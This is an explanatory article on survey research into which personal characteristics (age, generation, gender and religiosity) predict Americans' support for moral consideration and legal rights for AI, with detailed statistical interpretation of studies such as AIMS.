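# Individual predictors of support for AI moral consideration

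## What counts as moral consideration of AI, and how its predictors are measured

Moral consideration of a being means treating its interests as mattering for its own sake, regardless of its usefulness to others. Most people extend it to other humans and, less consistently, to animals. Philosophers have long argued over whether artificial intelligence could qualify. Since about 2020, psychologists and legal scholars have also asked the public, mainly in the United States, and have looked for personal characteristics that distinguish people who would grant AI some moral standing from those who would not. The characteristics they test most often are age, gender, religiosity, political ideology, attitudes to animals, exposure to science fiction and frequency of AI use. Researchers call a characteristic a predictor when it is associated with higher or lower support. The term does not imply causation,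 and most of the evidence is correlational.

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings a person believes are owed moral consideration. Many people treat sentience, the capacity for positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering, as the criterion for inclusion. Moral consideration differs from support for legal rights. De Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, describe a moral patient as an agent that others can wrong, and note that organisations own property and enter into contracts under merely legal rights. People accept that companies have these rights without believing that companies can suffer. Support for a robot's right to enter into contracts is therefore poor evidence of moral consideration unless we know why the respondent supports it.

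### From concern to legal rights

The longest-running source of survey items is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a US research nonprofit, has run since 2021. In the first wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*) asked people how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, including companion robots, factory robots, AI personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains. Of the AIMS questions, this comes closest to measuring how much concern people feel, although the word "should" makes it partly a question about duty.

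Other items in the same survey concern how people ought to treat sentient AI, and agreement varied widely with small changes in wording. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, 48% that they deserve a place in the moral circle, and roughly a quarter that their welfare is among the world's most important social issues. These percentages exclude people who chose "No opinion", an average of 17% across these items. When Pauketat and colleagues combined items into an index, they included those people and scored their "No opinion" answers at the midpoint.

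*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) measured nine outcomes in the same 283 people, so it is the best study for seeing how closely the measures agree.

| Outcome | What respondents did | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (current AI; future AI) | Rated capacities such as "having feelings" and "thinking analytically" | 0 to 100 | 36.38; 54.76 |
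| Sentience value (current AI; future AI) | Judged whether artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings | 1 to 7 | 1.92; 3.15 |
| Moral expansiveness | Placed 12 entities, from family members to robots, in circles of concern | 0 to 36 | 17.29 |
| Moral exclusion | Responded to items such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", scored in reverse | 1 to 7 | 5.00 |
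| Activism | Rated their willingness to act for AI rights, for instance by taking part in a campaign on the internet | 1 to 7 | 2.67 |
| Policy support | Responded to six proposals, one of them a ban on cruel treatment of autonomous AI | 1 to 5 | 2.50 |
| Donation | Kept or gave away a $2 bonus | $0 to $2 | $0.29 |

Moral exclusion, which the paper also calls scope of justice, means withholding standards of fairness from a group. Higher scores mean less moral consideration, so a predictor that raises support for AI moral consideration should have a negative sign on this measure and a positive sign on the others.

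Mind perception, the degree to which a person attributes mental capacities to an entity, can be an outcome or a predictor, depending on the analysis. Pauketat and Anthis treat it as one form of moral consideration. But someone can believe that a being has feelings and still give those feelings no weight, as the treatment of farmed animals suggests, and it is just as natural to treat mind perception as a cause of moral consideration.

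Moral expansiveness and donation measure moral consideration of AI only loosely. Only two of the twelve entities on the expansiveness scale are artificial, so a respondent who cares about refugees, chickens and coral reefs can score high while having no moral concern for robots. For the donation, respondents chose among five organisations that the researchers described as reducing the suffering of nonhumans, and Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund received the most. The donation was the only outcome that cost respondents money, but it mostly measured generosity to animals.

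Pauketat and Anthis found that moral exclusion correlated at −.80 with activism and −.81 with policy support, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. These correlations are about as strong as those between separate attitude scales get. Moral expansiveness correlated at only .30 with policy support and .08 with the perception of mind in current AI. All correlations with donation were between −.17 and .17. Pauketat and Anthis then ran a factor analysis, which groups items by how closely their answers move together. Fairness, activism, policy support and the value of future AI's feelings formed one group, which they call practical consideration. Most of the expansiveness items formed another, and judgements about AI's emotional and cognitive capacities were separate from both. A finding about "moral consideration" in one of these groups may therefore not apply to the others.

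Answers to questions about legal rights are harder to interpret because people can support a right for reasons other than the robot's welfare. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) asked respondents about eleven rights, including rights to sue and be sued, to hold assets, to privacy and to life. Scholars have proposed letting robots hold assets, for instance, so that courts have something to confiscate. The right against cruel treatment was the only one with average support above neutral before respondents received any background information, but even this right can be justified as protecting humans, since people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to one another. The study also randomly varied the phrasing, which affected the answers. Some respondents read that robots should have "the right to be paid for their work", while others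 read that robots should receive payment.

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked separately about general legal protection and particular legal powers. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much the legal system should protect a group's welfare, respondents gave sentient AI an average of 50. Only 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that some sentient AI should count as a person in law, and 35% would let it bring a lawsuit. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a similar gap. In their survey, 48% of the US public agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment, and 36% that it should have some civil and political rights. They also asked whether the welfare of such systems deserves protection for their own sake, which is the closest of all these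 items to the definition of moral consideration. The public was largely divided on this question.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI is hard to interpret because a person might want a ban out of concern for the AI's suffering or for human safety. AIMS groups such items into an index called AS (artificial sentience) Caution, which it lists among its moral consideration measures. In the 2021 data, however, AS Caution did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AI, so it is safer to treat the two separately.

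### Sentient AI and AI in general

Most of the AIMS items on treatment and policy concern "sentient robots/AIs", after a definition of the term. Martínez and Winter asked about AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were already confident that a system had subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Lima and colleagues asked about robots or AI programs, described in some versions as "fully autonomous", without stipulating that these were sentient or had subjective experience. Pauketat and Anthis also asked about robots and AI as a group, defined broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains.

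When people answer a question about AI in general, they judge both whether it can feel and what people would owe it if it could. Telling them to assume the AI is sentient removes the first judgement, which can change which of two people appears more supportive. Suppose one person gives a robot a 10% chance of feeling anything but thinks every feeling being deserves full protection, while another gives it a 50% chance but thinks a machine's feelings deserve half weight. If each multiplies the chance by the weight, the second person is more supportive on a question about robots in general (0.25 against 0.10), but the first is twice as supportive on a question about sentient robots (1 against 0.5).

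The wording of a question can also affect which characteristics predict support. A characteristic that mainly makes people readier to see minds in machines can predict answers about AI in general but not answers about AI described as sentient. A characteristic that mainly affects which sentient beings people think deserve protection should show up more clearly when sentience is part of the question. A null result with one kind of item therefore doesn't refute a positive result with the other.

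Some respondents probably don't fully accept the stipulation that the AI is sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the 2024 wave of AIMS, 35% of a nationally representative sample thought sentient AI possible, 25% thought it impossible and 40% were unsure. Someone who thinks it impossible may answer a question about sentient AI on principle, or may express less support because of that disbelief. The report on the 2021 wave acknowledges that such questions may seem irrelevant to some respondents, which is one reason it offered them "No opinion" as an answer.

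It also matters whether respondents are asked about current or future AI. Pauketat and Anthis found that perceptions of mind in the two correlated at .57, so a predictor could easily work for one and not the other. Respondents rated the cognitive abilities of current and future AI similarly but attributed more emotion to future AI.

### The main surveys

Most of what researchers know about predictors of support comes from a handful of American samples. Several were recruited through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, platforms where people take online studies for pay. The polling company Ipsos recruited the main AIMS samples.

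| Survey | When | People analysed | Recruitment | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Published 2020 | 1,270, plus 164 in a repeat | Mechanical Turk; Qualtrics for the repeat | Eleven rights for robots and AI |
| Martínez and Winter | Published 2021 | 1,061 | Prolific, representative quotas | Legal protection, personhood and standing for sentient AI |
| Pauketat and Anthis | 2021, published 2022 | 283 of 300 recruited | Prolific | The nine outcomes above |
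| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | November to December 2021 | 1,232 | Ipsos, balanced to the census | Concern, treatment, activism, mind perception, caution |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2023 | April to May 2023 | 1,169 | Same method as 2021 | Same as 2021 |
| Sentience Institute, AIMS supplement | May to July 2023 | 1,099 | Nationally representative | AI safety, risk and regulation, with items on AI minds and treatment |
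| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults; 582 AI researchers | Prolific, representative quotas; email to published researchers | Protections, rights and duties of AI with subjective experience |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2024 | November to December 2024 | 1,099; 1,510 | Ipsos; Prolific, representative quotas | Same core items as 2021 |

A sample's makeup limits which predictors it can test. Pauketat and Anthis's sample was young and liberal, with an average age of 34, an average political self-placement of 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and only 22 people aged 58 or older. When few respondents are at one end of a characteristic, its correlations with other variables tend to be weaker. The sample is therefore better suited to testing whether beliefs about technology predict support than whether age or ideology does. Lima and colleagues' sample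 also leaned young and liberal, with 48% liberals, 28% conservatives and 3% in the oldest age band. When they repeated the study with a demographically matched sample of 164 people, the eleven rights came out in much the same order of popularity. This supports the ranking, but the repeat sample is too small to confirm which kinds of people favour the rights.

The Ipsos samples are better in this respect. The researchers balanced them to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, but not on religion or politics, which the census does not record. Weighting reduces precision, so the 1,232 respondents of 2021 provide about as much statistical information as 942 unweighted ones. Dreksler and colleagues did set a quota for political affiliation in their public sample. Their researcher sample consists of 6% of the people who received the invitation. Their regressions on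 age, gender, AI use, politics and religiosity are exploratory and appear in a supplement.

Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS and a supplement in 2025, and its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports results from 2026. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen from 75% in 2021 to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them has fallen from 59% to 51%. The share of Americans who think some current AIs are sentient has barely changed, at 17%. The correlations between support and its predictors may have changed since 2021, when ChatGPT had not yet been released. They would be the same if everyone's support had dropped by the same amount, but the drop may have been uneven.

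### How to read the numbers

The correlation, written r, is the simplest measure of association. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. Correlations of around .10 are ordinary between a single personal characteristic and a broad attitude, and .30 would be striking. Two scales that measure nearly the same attitude can easily correlate above .50, so a high correlation sometimes means that their questions overlap.

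Statistical significance depends on sample size as well as the strength of an association. By the usual rule, a result is significant if data this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when no association exists. With 1,232 people, a correlation of about .06 is significant; with 283, it takes about .12. A large AIMS wave can therefore detect an association too weak to matter much, while the smaller Prolific study can miss one of the same strength.

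To measure gaps between two groups, such as men and women, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers around the average). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 71% of the time at d = 0.8. The gap between current and future AI in Pauketat and Anthis's mind perception ratings is about 0.86. Lima and colleagues report Hedges' g, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. In their study, adding the words "fully autonomous" raised initial support for rights by a g of only 0.10.

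Regression estimates the association of each predictor with the outcome while holding the others in the model fixed. An unstandardised coefficient, b, is in the original units. In the model for future mind perception, age has b = −0.27: each additional year of age goes with a rating about a quarter of a point lower on the 100-point scale. That looks negligible until one recalls that ages differ by decades. The standardised coefficient, β, puts every predictor on one footing, as the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Ages in this sample have a standard deviation of 13.00 years and the ratings one of 22.68 points, so

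β = −0.27 × 13.00 / 22.68 ≈ −.15.

Cohen's benchmarks for r also serve as a rough guide to β. The 2021 AIMS report gives unstandardised coefficients, which one cannot use to rank the predictors because their units differ. The coefficient for age is per year, while the one for veganism is the difference between vegans and non-vegans. Units also differ between surveys, since a one-point step in political views is larger on the five-point scale of AIMS 2024 than on the seven-point scale of Pauketat and Anthis.

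Poor measurement also weakens coefficients. Cronbach's alpha measures the consistency of a multi-item scale. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and .70 is a common minimum. Alpha was .91 for the moral exclusion scale but only .50 for the scale measuring threat to human identity, so the weak results for identity threat may be due to the scale's questions as much as to respondents' views.

Variance explained (R²) is the share of the differences between people that a whole model accounts for. For a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so an r of .30 corresponds to 9%. The thirty predictors in Pauketat and Anthis together explained 70% of the variance in moral exclusion, 44% in future mind perception and 17% in moral expansiveness. But thirty predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain about 11% by chance in a sample of this size, and the adjusted R² for moral expansiveness,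 which corrects for this, is only 7%.

Chance can also make individual coefficients look significant. Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons between AIMS 2021 and AIMS 2023. If nothing had changed, a 5% threshold would still have produced four or five "significant" differences on average. False discovery rate (FDR) correction limits the share of such chance findings among the results that researchers declare significant. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank. With 93 tests, the threshold is 0.05/93 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/93 for the second smallest, and so on. Researchers find the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Nine of the 93 changes remained significant after correction. In Pauketat and Anthis, several apparent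 effects were no longer significant after correction, including that of identity threat on future mind perception, where the p-value rose from below .05 to .214.

Most of the coefficients from Pauketat and Anthis come from hierarchical regression, in which the researchers add predictors in blocks and record how much R² rises at each step. They used six:

1. Demographics, a block that also holds diet, religion, politics and frequency of interaction with AI.
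2. Orientation to the future and a habit of abstract thinking.
3. Preference for social hierarchy, and sci-fi fan identity, meaning how far a person sees being a science fiction fan as part of who they are.
4. Broad outlooks, such as global citizenship, anthropomorphism (the tendency to attribute human-like qualities to nonhuman things) and techno-animism (the belief that technological objects can have a spirit or life force).
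5. Attitudes to technology, among them perceived threat and substratism, which means valuing a being less because it is made of non-biological material.
6. Positive and negative emotions towards AI.

Each published coefficient comes from the step at which the predictor first entered the model, so it is adjusted for the other predictors in the same and earlier blocks but not for those in later ones. For example, the coefficient for sci-fi fan identity is adjusted for age and politics but not for techno-animism or substratism. If fans support AI rights because fandom has made them readier to see life in machines, the coefficient includes that indirect effect. Substratism entered at the fifth step, so its coefficient is adjusted for nearly all the other predictors.

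A predictor entered early in a regression usually looks stronger, because it is credited with any explanatory power it shares with predictors entered later. Pauketat and Anthis chose the order on the theory that specific attitudes to technology grow out of more general traits, so a reader who doubts that theory has reason to be cautious about comparing coefficients from different steps. Late entry can hide a real association. For example, if older people oppose AI rights because they doubt that machines could feel, adjusting for beliefs about machine minds would push the coefficient for age towards zero, even though older people are more likely to oppose AI rights.

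## Age and gender

Surveys of support for AI moral consideration record age in years, and researchers sometimes group respondents into generations. The surveys differ slightly in how they handle gender. Pauketat and Anthis compared men with a combined group of women and non-binary respondents, Dreksler and colleagues analysed only people who answered "man" or "woman", and AIMS uses a two-category classification from the companies that supply its samples.

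One might expect older people to be less supportive, because they formed their ideas about machines before conversational AI existed, tend to use AI less, and are more conservative on average. The effect of gender is harder to predict. If women care more about animals, that concern may extend to AI, but if men are more interested in technology, they may be more willing to consider that AI might deserve moral concern.

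### Age and generation

Pauketat and Anthis entered age in the first block of their regressions. Its standardised coefficient was −.15 for perceptions of mind in future AI, −.07 for moral expansiveness and .12 for moral exclusion. Since the exclusion scale is scored in the opposite direction, all three coefficients point towards less consideration among older people. Only the coefficient for perceptions of mind was significant before FDR correction, which raised its p-value to .085.

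These coefficients are small and have wide margins of error. For future mind perception, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to −0.05 points per year of age, so being forty years older could correspond to a rating 2 to 19 points lower on the 100-point scale. For moral exclusion, the estimate is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for the same age difference, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

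Pauketat and Anthis then compared four generations. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered, and it did not adjust for politics, AI use or any other variable. In 2021, Generation Z respondents were 18 to 25, Millennials 26 to 41, Generation X 42 to 57 and Boomers 58 to 76. The table gives each generation's average. Its last two columns, calculated from the published statistics, give the gap between Generation Z and Boomers and the share of variance that generation explains.

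| Outcome | Gen Z (81 people) | Millennials (131) | Gen X (49) | Boomers (22) | Gen Z minus Boomers (d) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, current AI (0 to 100) | 37.26 | 38.73 | 30.83 | 31.45 | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| Mind perception, future AI (0 to 100) | 59.63 | 55.17 | 49.53 | 46.00 | 0.65 | 3.4% |
| Value of current AI's feelings (1 to 7) | 1.87 | 2.17 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 4.4% |
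| Value of future AI's feelings (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.84 | 0.98 | 6.9% |
| Moral expansiveness (0 to 36) | 17.65 | 17.08 | 17.90 | 15.86 | 0.43 | 1.2% |
| Moral exclusion (1 to 7, higher = less consideration) | 4.85 | 4.78 | 5.52 | 5.68 | −0.58 | 4.1% |
| Activism (1 to 7) | 2.96 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 1.67 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| Policy support (1 to 5) | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.20 | 1.81 | 0.97 | 6.9% |
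| Donation ($0 to $2) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.2% |

Generations differed significantly on every outcome except perceptions of mind in current AI, moral expansiveness and donation. These null results are too weak to support Pauketat and Anthis's suggestion that these three aspects of moral consideration may be universal across generations. With 22 Boomers, a difference between them and Generation Z has to reach a d of nearly 0.5 to be significant even before correction, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in expansiveness. Donations mostly went to animal charities, so they have little bearing on AI.

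The gap between older and younger people was at least as wide on policy support and on the value of future AI's feelings as on mind perception. If older people were less supportive only because they doubt that machines can have minds, the gap should be widest on mind perception. Older respondents may therefore also differ in what they think people would owe to an AI that had feelings, although the sample is too small to rank the gaps with confidence.

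Even Generation Z's average policy support, 2.68, is below the scale's midpoint of 3. On average, the youngest adults in the sample mildly opposed the six proposals, and the oldest opposed them more firmly.

### How a large gap can explain little variance

Both figures in the policy support row are correct, though they seem contradictory. The d of 0.97 is large by Cohen's convention, but generation accounts for only 6.9% of the variance.

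The gap between the two averages is 2.68 − 1.81 = 0.87 points. Individual answers within these two generations have a combined standard deviation of about 0.89, so

d = 0.87 / 0.89 ≈ 0.97.

At that distance, a random member of Generation Z would outscore a random Boomer about 75% of the time. For variance explained, the starting point is the F-statistic, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation inside the groups. Pauketat and Anthis report F(3, 279) = 6.86, where 3 is the number of groups minus one and 279 is the number of people minus the number of groups. The share of variance explained is

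(3 × 6.86) / (3 × 6.86 + 279) = 20.58 / 299.58 ≈ 6.9%.

The first calculation uses only the two extreme generations and takes no account of how many people belong to each. The second covers everyone. For two groups that make up shares p and q of a sample, the connection between the two measures is

R² = d² / (d² + 1/(pq)).

Generation Z outnumbered Boomers by 81 to 22, so 1/(pq) is about 5.95 and a d of 0.97 explains 14% of the variance among these two generations. If the two groups were the same size, 1/(pq) would be 4 and the same d would explain 19%. A small group can't account for many of the differences between people, however unusual its members are. Including the other 180 respondents lowers the figure from 14% to 7%. Most of them are Millennials, whose average is only 0.05 points below Generation Z's, so generation makes almost no difference for three-quarters of the sample.

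The large gap fairly describes the difference between the youngest and oldest respondents. The 7% better shows how well generation predicts an individual's answer. Knowing someone's generation reduces the typical error from about 1.01 points to 0.98. But the 7% depends partly on how many people from each generation took part. If the four generations had been equal in size, with the same averages and spreads, generation would have explained about 13% of the variance.

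The size of the gap is also uncertain because the sample includes so few Boomers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5. Older people who take paid studies on Prolific may also be unusual for their age, and are probably more at ease with technology than their peers.

Age differences seem stronger in the generation comparison than in the regression, partly because the comparison doesn't control for politics and AI use, which can account for some of the difference between young and old. The regression also assumes that each additional year of age has the same effect, but policy support hardly differs between Generation Z and Millennials and then drops among people over 41. A straight line fitted to this pattern understates the difference between the younger and older groups.

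### Age in larger samples

AIMS is much better suited to studying older people because 45% of respondents in its 2021 wave were 55 or older. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,500 responses from the 2021 wave and both 2023 surveys and found many significant differences in opinion by age and gender. These differences remained after correction for family-wise error, which is stricter than FDR correction because it limits the chance of even one false finding. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the age differences.

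However, the surveys cover perceived threat, bans and forecasts as well as moral consideration, and the paper gives the direction and size of each difference only in its supplementary models. Its general statement shows that age is related to some opinions about AI, but not that older Americans are less willing to grant AI moral consideration.

Dreksler and colleagues found that older respondents among the US public were less likely to think that an AI with subjective experience should have autonomy to act freely, "computing rights" such as updates and access to energy, or accountability for its actions. The regressions controlled for gender, religiosity, political orientation and use of generative AI. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, and only about 320 to 330 people answered each of these questions. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about .11 to be statistically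 significant.

Accountability is a duty, so reluctance to impose it is little evidence of low moral concern. Together, the three results suggest that older people are less inclined to treat AI as an agent that makes its own choices and answers for them. They don't establish whether older people are also less inclined to protect AI from harm. For legal protection, respect and care, the significant results that Dreksler and colleagues describe in words concern politics and AI use. This is weak evidence that age matters less for protection, because they describe only some of their significant results and could have left out one for age.

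The paper states that no personal characteristic predicted when the public expected AI with subjective experience to exist. This counts against the idea that older people are less supportive because they think such AI is further off. But the test is weak because some respondents gave dates centuries away, and such extreme answers can hide a modest association.

### Ageing, birth cohort and familiarity

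If older people are less supportive, they may have become so as they aged, or their generation may always have been less supportive. Today's young adults would lose some of their sympathy for AI under the first explanation, whereas under the second, public support would grow as they replace older generations. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, since everyone who was 60 in 2021 was born around 1961.

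Repeated surveys help less than one might expect because they introduce a third influence, which is the time of the survey. Events such as the release of ChatGPT can change the views of people of all ages. In the simplest model,

support = a × age + c × birth year + t × survey year,

where a is the effect of ageing by a year, c the effect of being born a year later and t the effect of a year's events. Comparing two people in the same survey who are a year apart in age gives a − c. Comparing people of the same age in surveys a year apart gives c + t. Following people born in the same year from one survey to the next gives a + t, but this is just the sum of the other two results and adds no information. There are three unknowns and only two independent equations, and further waves don't supply the third.

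Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, combined the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS (2,401 people) and included both age and survey year in their regressions. In terms of the model above, their age coefficient estimates a − c, so it cannot show whether a difference comes from ageing or birth cohort. Their outcomes were six forecasts about a world with widespread sentient AI, such as whether people would exploit its labour, rather than respondents' own moral consideration. They name mind perception, anthropomorphism and political orientation as the predictors with significant effects on all six forecasts, and do not include age.

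Repeated surveys can still rule out some explanations. Ageing can't have caused the fall between 2021 and 2026 in agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect, because the average age of American adults barely changes in five years. Replacing older generations with more supportive younger ones would have raised agreement. The most likely explanation is that something during those years made people of many ages less sympathetic. Pauketat and colleagues found that perceived threat from AI and perceptions of mind in current AI both rose between 2021 and 2023.

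A sudden change in support at a particular age is easier to interpret than a gradual one. In Pauketat and Anthis's 2021 data, policy support drops at about age 42, between Millennials and Generation X. A survey in 2031 should find the drop at about 52 if the cause is birth cohort, or still at about 42 if people become less supportive when they reach middle age. Over five years of AIMS data, a cohort effect would have moved the drop only to about 47, which would be hard to see in broad age bands. The drop may also be due to chance, since the sample was small and included only 49 members of Generation X.

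AIMS recruits new respondents for each wave, so it can track a generation's average but cannot show which individuals changed their minds. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show this. It could also test, for example, whether people who start using AI regularly become more supportive than otherwise similar people who don't. It would not by itself separate the effects of ageing from those of events that affect everyone.

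Familiarity with technology could explain either an ageing effect or a cohort effect. Older people may be less supportive because they have less experience with AI, in which case the age gap should shrink as they take it up. If frequency of use were the whole explanation, age would have no association with support among people who use AI equally often. Pauketat and Anthis controlled for frequency of use, as did Dreksler and colleagues, who still found associations with age. But frequency of use is a crude measure of familiarity, because someone who first used a chatbot at 65 and someone who grew up with voice assistants could report the same current use. Researchers could test the explanation better by reporting the age coefficient before and after adding AI use to the model, since the change would show how much of the age gap use can account for.

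### Gender

Pauketat and Anthis found no significant gender difference in any of the three regressions they present in full. The coefficients for being a woman or non-binary were −.08 for future mind perception, .04 for moral expansiveness and .02 for moral exclusion.

A standardised coefficient (β) for a two-group characteristic understates the gap between the groups. When a sample is split about 60 to 40, group membership has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the gap is about twice the coefficient. The unstandardised coefficients can be used to express the gap and its uncertainty in standard deviations of the outcome.

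| Outcome | Women and non-binary respondents minus men (points) | Gap in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, future AI | −3.88 | −0.17 | −0.43 to 0.09 |
| Moral expansiveness | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.18 to 0.35 |
| Moral exclusion | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.21 to 0.30 |

These intervals rule out large gender gaps but not small ones. In a sample of this size, a gap has to be about 0.25 standard deviations to be significant. In the 2021 wave of AIMS, a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations is enough, even allowing for the precision lost to weighting.

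The significant gender differences that Anthis and colleagues found in AIMS therefore do not contradict Pauketat and Anthis, who found none. Some of those differences may also concern bans or perceived threat rather than moral consideration. As with age, finding differences does not establish which gender is more supportive of protecting AI, or by how much.

Dreksler and colleagues report the clearest directional results, but mostly on questions other than support for AI moral consideration. In their public sample, women agreed more than men that society should protect animals and the environment for their own sake. Women were also more opposed to developing AI with subjective experience, and to governments waiting until such systems exist or are imminent before regulating them. Either kind of opposition could come from concern for the AI, for people or for both.

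In the same set of questions, participants said whether society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake. Dreksler and colleagues do not mention a gender difference on that item. Even if women's greater concern for animals did extend to AI, a gap of the same size would be harder to detect, because answers varied much more for AI with subjective experience (a standard deviation of 1.36 on a scale from −2 to 2) than for animals (0.77). A gap of 0.2 points would be a Cohen's d of 0.26 for animals but 0.15 for AI.

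Some of these exploratory findings are weak evidence. For example, women in the sample of AI researchers were more likely than men to support immediate regulation, and also more likely to support never regulating. This is more plausibly due to chance than to real conflicting preferences, because few women took part and each respondent saw only some of the statements.

### Could two gender differences cancel out?

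Opposing effects may explain the weak gender results. Women's greater concern for animals could raise their support for AI moral consideration, while men's greater interest in technology could raise theirs. These effects might offset each other, leaving an overall difference close to zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that women score 0.30 standard deviations higher than men on concern for animals, and that each standard deviation of this concern adds 0.30 to support for AI moral consideration. This would raise women's support relative to men's by 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. If women also score 0.40 standard deviations lower on interest in technology, and each standard deviation of that interest adds 0.20 to support, this would lower their relative support by 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The net difference would be 0.01, which no ordinary survey could distinguish from zero.

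The result would depend on which variables the researchers control for. If they control for concern for animals, only the technology path remains and women appear less supportive by 0.08, whereas women appear more supportive by 0.09 if they control for interest in technology instead. The wording of the question would also matter. Concern for animals is probably more relevant to a question about torturing sentient AI, and interest in technology to one about letting robots own property, so women could be more supportive on the first and less supportive on the second without inconsistency.

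The evidence for the two paths is uneven. Dreksler and colleagues' finding about animal protection supports the first step of the animal path. Pauketat and colleagues' finding from the 2021 wave of AIMS supports the second step, since people who gave more moral consideration to animals also tended to give more to AI.

The technology path has less support. Pauketat and Anthis measured affinity for technology with items such as "I relate well to technology and machines", and it did not significantly predict future mind perception (β = −.02), moral expansiveness (.11) or moral exclusion (−.04). But these coefficients are adjusted for how often participants interacted with AI and for sci-fi fan identity, both of which did predict mind perception and moral exclusion. If interest in technology works by leading people to use AI or become science fiction fans, the adjustment would have hidden most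 of its effect.

The gender coefficients in the same study cannot show whether this explanation is right. They are adjusted for diet, which partly captures concern for animals, and for frequency of interaction with AI, which partly captures interest in technology, so they leave out part of any effect gender has through either one. A coefficient near zero would therefore be expected if gender mattered only through these two paths, or if it didn't matter at all. The estimates are in the direction the explanation predicts, with women and non-binary respondents lower on future mind perception and higher on moral expansiveness, but both differences are well within the margin of error.

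Dreksler and colleagues' results on AI development are equally ambiguous. Women were more opposed than men to building AI with subjective experience, which could reflect lower enthusiasm for technology or the same protective attitude they expressed towards animals.

Neither Pauketat and Anthis nor Dreksler and colleagues report testing the two paths against each other. Such a test would estimate the gender gap without controls, then add concern for animals and interest in technology, first separately and then together. If the explanation is right, the gap should move in opposite directions when each is added alone. The public AIMS data include gender, attitudes to animals, ownership of AI devices and exposure to stories and news about AI, although none of these measures interest in technology directly. The combined 2021 and 2023 waves are large enough for this test. With associations like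 those in the example, researchers could detect both paths even if the total gender gap were zero.

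## Religiosity

Religiosity includes affiliation (the religion a person identifies with), attendance (how often they go to services), importance (how much religion matters in their life), and specific beliefs. These need not go together. For example, someone who never attends services may still believe that humans have souls. People who believe that only humans have souls have a reason to deny AI moral standing, whereas a religious duty of compassion, or an animist belief that rivers or machines have spirits, could make people more willing to grant it.

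Surveys have mostly measured how religious people are rather than what they believe. Pauketat and Anthis asked for respondents' religion but compared only religious with non-religious people, which put Catholics and Buddhists in the same group. Webster and Ivanov (2024), in *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, used a more detailed scale but studied how much people like robots, not whether people think robots deserve moral consideration.

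| Survey | Measure of religiosity | Related beliefs measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and Anthis | Religion, analysed as religious or not religious | Techno-animism |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | Religiosity, as one of the demographic characteristics | Techno-animism, including "Artificial beings contain a spirit" |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Self-rating from 1 (not at all religious) to 7 (very religious) | Whether AI could have emotions, free will and other capacities |
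| Webster and Ivanov | Agreement with three statements, such as "Religion plays an important role in my life" | Whether robots will dehumanise society |

Pauketat and Anthis asked about souls most directly, with the item "Human beings contain a spirit", but removed it from their techno-animism scale because it fitted poorly with the other items.

### Religiosity and support for AI moral consideration

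Pauketat and Anthis found no significant difference between religious and non-religious people in the three regressions they present in full. The table shows the gaps between the two groups, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Outcome | β for being non-religious | Non-religious minus religious, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, future AI | .02 | 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.29 |
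| Moral expansiveness | −.09 | −0.18 | −0.44 to 0.07 |
| Moral exclusion (higher = less consideration) | −.03 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |

The estimates differ in direction. Non-religious respondents were slightly more inclined to see minds in future AI and to apply standards of fairness to it, but their moral circles were slightly narrower. All three differences could easily be due to chance.

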